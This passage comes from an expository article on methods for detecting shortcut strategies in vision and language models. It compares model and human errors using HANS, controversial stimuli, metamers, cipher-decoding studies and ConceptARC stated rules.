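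Shortening the exposure gave people one of the classifiers' limits, but it may also have deprived them of fine detail that the classifiers had. At 40 milliseconds, people may see only an object's overall shape and colour, and some confused a jellyfish with a lampshade. The classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely more on structure and networks rely more on detail. They infer this from examples and did not vary structure and detail separately.

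Gemini 1.5 Flash was wrong on only about two of the rotated pictures, too few to compare its errors with people's. The objects may also have been in its training data, since the researchers took them from a public website.

### Different but sound

A model's strategy may work just as well as people's even when it clearly differs from theirs. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways of judging language models unfairly by human standards.

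Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the bias of assuming that a model which fails a test must lack the ability being tested. Their point extends Firestone's argument to language models. The model may instead have failed because of unequal preparation for the test, as in the dispute over nested clauses, or because of too little computation. They describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to work out whether jars or glow sticks were too big in a sentence about making lamps. It wrongly chose the jars after few repetitions but correctly chose the glow sticks after more.

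Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that if a model succeeds by a non-human method, its ability isn't general. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that has memorised a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition that people don't use. Only the second model can solve sums that aren't in the table, and Millière and Rathkopf see no reason to call it less competent because its method is unusual.

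The definition of a shortcut supports them, because it doesn't require a strategy to differ from human ones. Human strategies can be shortcuts too, such as the children's habit of always borrowing from the leftmost digit.

Whether a strategy is sound depends on where it will be used. A complete table of two-digit sums is reliable as long as it only has to add two-digit numbers. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a more realistic case, an experiment in which networks trained only on adversarial images classified new, natural photographs well. Removing easily disrupted features from the training images made networks harder to fool, but also less accurate on natural photographs. These features therefore carry real information about objects, although people make little use of them. A network that relies on them can be sound for sorting holiday photographs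 but unsafe where someone might tamper with the images.

Removing a regularity can also make a test harder in an unintended way. Language models did well on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but much worse when researchers scrambled the order of the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly. The models used a shortcut if they relied on the familiar alphabet, but not if they understood the analogy and failed only at counting. A separate test of counting would help to decide between these explanations.

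Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thinking is the right standard because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and language models learn from human text. They accept human thinking as a starting point for research, but not as a condition a model must meet. That seems right for detecting shortcuts. But a model meant to explain human thinking, as in the debate over vision, would still fail if it used a sound non-human strategy.

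### Which people are the standard?

A mismatch also depends on which people took the test. On silhouettes, some pairs of people agreed much less than others, so two people can differ greatly even though both are human. Firestone notes that a small child would almost certainly score badly on the behavioural part of the Brain-Score benchmark, despite having a human brain.

A mismatch may also reflect a difference in expertise. When Ollikka and colleagues chose which wrong answers to include in their test, they left out any that a non-specialist would confuse with the right one, such as "labrador" for a golden retriever. A dog breeder could easily tell those two apart. Networks trained on ImageNet learn to distinguish many breeds, so their mistakes on pictures of dogs might differ from an ordinary person's in the way a breeder's do.

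Some human mistakes have nothing to do with strategy. People in the untimed pose test got 2% of the upright objects wrong, and Ollikka and colleagues attribute most of these errors to wrong key presses and misunderstood names. Zhou and Firestone left out people who typically answered in under a second, because those people were probably clicking without looking.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that accurate claims about algorithms depend on measuring people rigorously as well. Comparing a model with each participant separately can help, because a model that differs from the average person may still fall within the range of individual participants. A study of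 expert work also needs expert participants.

### Combining errors with a changed cue

Comparing errors and removing a suspected cue provide different evidence, so researchers should do both. They should also test people on the altered items. If people still succeed, the items contain enough information for a correct answer. A model that fails them was then probably depending on the missing cue, unless the change made the task harder for the model in some other way. In practice, the model's performance often falls only partly, which makes the conclusion weaker.

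Some models can't yet be placed in the table below. For instance, the models that beat people on distorted images probably belong in the bottom row, but they may be using the background, and nobody has tested them with the background removed.

| | Performance survives without the cue | Performance collapses without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Errors match people's | The model doesn't need this cue. A shared strategy is more likely, but items that are hard for everyone could also explain the match. | The model needs the cue. If people still succeed without it, a shortcut is likely despite the match. If people fail too, they may share the shortcut, or the cue may be essential to the task. |
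| Errors differ from people's | There is no evidence of this shortcut. The model may have a different but sound strategy, face different limits, or rely on a cue that nobody has tested. | A shortcut is likely if the cue is incidental and people still succeed without it. |

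## How can one find out which strategy a model uses?

Comparing errors can show that a model and a person solve a problem differently, but not how the model solves it. To identify the model's strategy, researchers list the strategies it might use, work out which errors each would produce, and choose items on which those predictions differ. Siegler did this with balance-beam problems for four rules that children might follow.

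Researchers who study animals face the same difficulty. A jay that finds its buried seeds might remember the place or smell the seeds. If an experimenter moves the seeds a short distance, a bird that relies on memory should dig in the old spot. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) call this difficulty the many-to-one mapping problem, because many mental processes can produce the same behaviour. They contrast "success testing", which asks whether an animal or machine can solve a problem, with "signature testing", which looks for the errors and biases that a particular process would produce.

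### Judging sentences by shared words

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". MNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs for training and testing models on recognizing entailment. After training on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on the MNLI test.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were getting such scores with a shortcut, labeling a pair an entailment whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. Of the MNLI training pairs like this, 2,158 support the rule and 261 contradict it, so a model that followed it would be right on about 89% of them.

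They wrote a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs, to detect this rule and two narrower ones. One narrower rule accepts the second sentence only if it appears in the first as an unbroken run of words. The other accepts it only if it appears there as a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. The table shows what each strategy predicts for four types of pair, and how often BERT was right on each. A dash means the rule makes no prediction.

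| First sentence | Second sentence | Shared words | Unbroken run | Complete unit | Meaning | BERT correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer was advised by the actor. | The actor advised the lawyer. | accept | – | – | accept | 95% |
| The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | accept | – | – | reject | 16% |
| The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | accept | accept | – | reject | 4% |
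| If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | accept | accept | accept | reject | 16% |

Guessing would give 50%, so BERT's errors were systematic. A model that called every pair an entailment would also fail on the last three types, but it could not have scored 84% on MNLI. The complete-unit rule alone would not explain failures on the second and third types. Of the three rules, the shared-words rule therefore fits BERT's errors best.

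The rule does not fully predict BERT's answers. BERT never rejected a pair that only swapped subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". But it correctly rejected 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", which the rule would accept, so it must have used some other information as well.

People made a different pattern of errors. The researchers tested 95 people online, after excluding 105 others who failed simple check questions. These people were right on 75% of the entailments and 77% of the other pairs, so they had no general tendency to judge a pair an entailment because its sentences shared words. Three linguists averaged 97%.

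BERT could also learn the distinction. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs of the same types to its training, none of them from HANS, it scored 100% on every part of the test. In another run, they left out the pairs in which a passive first sentence entails the second, but kept many in which it doesn't. BERT then wrongly rejected the second sentence in every test pair of the omitted type. It had apparently replaced the old shortcut with a new one, rejecting the second sentence whenever the first was passive. A test of the old shortcut alone would not have detected this.

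Copies of a model with the same design and training data can use different strategies, so a strategy found in one copy may not be the strategy of another. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's ordinary test items, but their scores on the swapped subjects and objects in HANS ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that did well on the shared-words items used grammatical structure, while the others treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words.

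BERT still has this weakness under ordinary training. In *UNMASK* (2026), it scored 9.5% on the shared-words pairs that are not entailments. A method that looks for shortcuts in the training data and corrects for them raised the score to 54%, though it varied greatly between training runs.

The evidence on later language models is less detailed. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HANS and similar tests. The models did poorly on HANS without an example in the prompt, but one example improved their scores considerably. These models had no training in following instructions, so they may not have understood the task without an example. Overall accuracy also can't show whether the remaining errors came from relying on shared words.

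*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) deleted words from the MNLI test items. Without the nouns, GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49%. RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, kept 72%. A model that still succeeds when much of the meaning is missing may be relying on a shortcut, but the remaining words can also contain real evidence, such as a "not" in one of the sentences.

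### Images on which models disagree

With HANS, the researchers had to think of the candidate strategies themselves. This is often hard for image models, because nobody can state in words what a network does. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) used working models as the candidates instead in *Controversial stimuli*. They created images on which two models gave different answers, then asked people what they saw. People can't agree with both models, so each image provides evidence against at least one of them.

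They began with nine models that recognise handwritten digits. Ordinary digits were of little use for comparing them, because accurate models mostly give the same answers. To make a controversial image for the digits 7 and 3, the researchers started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to raise this score:

score = the smallest of p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3) and 1 − p_B(7)

Here p_A(7) is the probability model A gives to a 7 being present, and the other terms are defined the same way. Suppose A gives 0.95 to a 7 and 0.10 to a 3, while B gives 0.90 to a 3 and 0.20 to a 7. The four numbers are then 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, and the score is the smallest of them, 0.80. The score is therefore high only if both models are confident and disagree. The researchers counted an image as controversial if it scored at least 0.75.

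Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary ones. A generative model predicted their ratings best. Such a model learns what each digit looks like and chooses the digit that best accounts for the image. When the researchers paired it with an ordinary classifier, the resulting image almost always looked to people like the digit the generative model had chosen. When they paired two ordinary classifiers, the images were often meaningless to people, which was evidence against both models.

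In a similar experiment with small photographs of objects, the best model was a hybrid of a classifier and a generative model. As with Imagen, something other than generative training might explain these results. Golan and colleagues tested several alternative explanations for the digit results. The generative model had a separate network for each digit, but giving an ordinary classifier the same structure did not make it more humanlike. Training a classifier on pictures that weren't digits did not stop it from classifying meaningless images as digits.

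No model fully explained people's answers, so the best candidate was only the closest of those tested.

### Inputs that a model treats as the same

One can also learn about a strategy by finding out what it ignores. *MAME*, a study that uses human feedback to explore perception, describes metamers as inputs that differ physically but are processed by a system as equivalent. For a model that ignores word order, "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" are metamers. One of the models that McCoy and colleagues tested on HANS had no information about word order, so no amount of training could have taught it to tell these sentences apart.

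In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to neural networks for vision and hearing. They started with a natural image or sound and generated a different one that produced nearly the same responses at a chosen stage of the network. If the network ignores the same differences as people, people should still recognise the generated version. But when the researchers matched responses at a late stage of the network, people often could not recognise the result.

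Matching internal responses are stronger evidence than a shared wrong answer. Two pictures can both get the label "dog" for different reasons, but if their internal responses match at one stage, no later stage can tell them apart. Metamers therefore show what information the network has discarded by that stage, which can rule out some strategies. They can't identify a strategy by themselves because they don't show how the network uses the information it keeps.

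### Predicting errors from a model's training

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for candidate strategies by considering the task a model was trained to do. Language models are trained mainly to predict the next word, and the researchers reasoned that this should affect how the models do other tasks, even ones where the likelihood of a sentence should make no difference.

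One such task is decoding a shift cipher, in which the writer has moved every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Someone who knows the procedure can move each letter back, whatever the message says. A model that is slightly unsure of the letters may instead be influenced by how common each possible answer is:

probability of an answer given the cipher text ∝ probability of the cipher text given the answer × probability of the answer

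Suppose the correct message is an odd sentence that fits the cipher text with a probability of 0.9, and a wrong message fits it with a probability of 0.1. If the wrong message is 100 times more common in ordinary text, the odds favour it by 10 to 0.9, or about 11 to 1. The researchers claim only that models should make the errors this calculation predicts, not that they do the calculation explicitly.

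To test this, they took sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words to make even less likely strings. They also compared common tasks with rare versions of about the same difficulty. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

| Task | What varied | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a 13-place cipher | the answer | 51 | 13 |
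| Reversing a list of words | the answer | 97 | 53 |
| Writing a 13-place cipher | the original sentence | 21 | 11 |
| Translating into Pig Latin | the version of Pig Latin | 42 | 23 |

GPT-4's wrong answers also fitted the prediction. When the correct decoding of a 12-place shift cipher was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". Someone who slipped while shifting letters would more likely produce a misspelt word than a fluent sentence with a different meaning. Difficulty with spelling is an unlikely cause, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of words correctly in a separate test.

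OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early test of whether training for reasoning would remove the effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1 did much better than earlier models on rare tasks. However, its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote more reasoning before giving unlikely answers.

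The amount of reasoning could reveal differences that accuracy did not. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more reasoning for the second letters. On an easy sorting test, it did about equally well at alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but on a harder test, where every word began with the same letter, it was clearly better at alphabetical order.

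These results are good evidence that the likelihood of an answer affects how models work, because the researchers predicted the pattern from the training task, but they don't identify the whole procedure. A model might shift the letters correctly and then "correct" the result to a likelier sentence, or it might guess the sentence from a few decoded words. Either strategy would do worse on unlikely answers. A person decoding a message might also guess a familiar word too early, so the effect doesn't necessarily indicate a non-human strategy.

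### Asking for the rule

Language models can also describe how they solved a problem. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to solve puzzles from ConceptARC and give a rule along with each answer. ConceptARC has 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside" and "above". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The models received the grids as numbers, with a different number for each colour.

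In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fit all the examples but gave a wrong answer on the new grid. The researchers classified such rules as correct but unintended.

The table shows, in percent, how many grids each solver got right and which rules it gave for those grids. The models could use Python. The figures for people's rules exclude the 19% that were missing or too unclear to classify.

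| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 91 | 4 | 5 |
| o3 | 76 | 73 | 21 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 72 | 20 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 80 | 10 | 9 |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but it reached many more of its correct answers with unintended rules. Many of these unintended rules were shortcuts, since the published percentages imply that o3 got the grid right about 96% of the time when it gave the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it gave an unintended one.

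Checking the rules a model gives can also show that it found the intended rule for a puzzle it got wrong. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it got 29% of the grids right but gave the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. It often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place.

Part of the difference from people may come from the format, because people saw colours while the models received numbers that they could sort or compare. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use some of the same shortcuts if given the numbers, but nobody has tested this. The results still show that a correct answer from these models was weaker evidence of the intended concept than one from a person.

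A more basic problem is that a stated rule may not describe the process that produced the answer. The researchers found that the grid followed from the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they could assess. But a model could find the answer one way and then state a different rule that gives the same grid. People can do this too, so the human rules have the same weakness.

The rules also varied between attempts. Each model tried 48 of the puzzles three times, and its rule fell into the same class all three times on only 54% to 56% of them. So even if every stated rule was accurate, a model may have no fixed strategy for a given puzzle. The overall shares of intended and unintended rules varied much less between attempts.

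### What each method requires

The methods suit different situations, depending on what researchers already know about the model and how much access they have to it.

| Method | What researchers need | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Items that separate listed strategies | A list of candidate strategies and the model's answers | The real strategy may not be on the list |
| Controversial stimuli | Several working models, their probabilities, and people's judgements | The best candidate may still be wrong |
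| Metamers | The model's internal responses and people's judgements | They show what the model ignores, not how it uses the rest |
| Predictions from training | Knowledge of the training task and estimates of what is common in the training data | Several strategies may predict the same errors |
| Stated rules | A model that can explain its answers and people to classify the rules | The model may not have used the rule it states |

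A rule stated by a model is most useful as a hypothesis to test. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude Sonnet 4's stated rule was to find the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked because shapes lower in the stack were partly covered. A researcher could draw a new stack in which the bottom shape fills more of its rectangle than the others. If Claude then chose a higher shape, that choice would be much better evidence that it used the rule than the statement itself. Cue-conflict images test for a texture preference in the same way.

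*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège et al., 2026) makes such items easier to produce. It presents a program that generates new puzzles and any number of grids for each, and reports tests of models on 1,600 puzzles with ten new grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%, so a single test grid would often have made it look as if the model had found the rule.

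Some of these failures could be slips in applying the right rule. A model that knew the rule but made a mistake on 5% of grids would solve all ten only about 60% of the time. But a wrong or incomplete rule probably explains many of the others. When the researchers trained a small network on three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58%. Three examples often fit several rules, as the teachers playing BUGGY discovered, and more examples rule some of them out.
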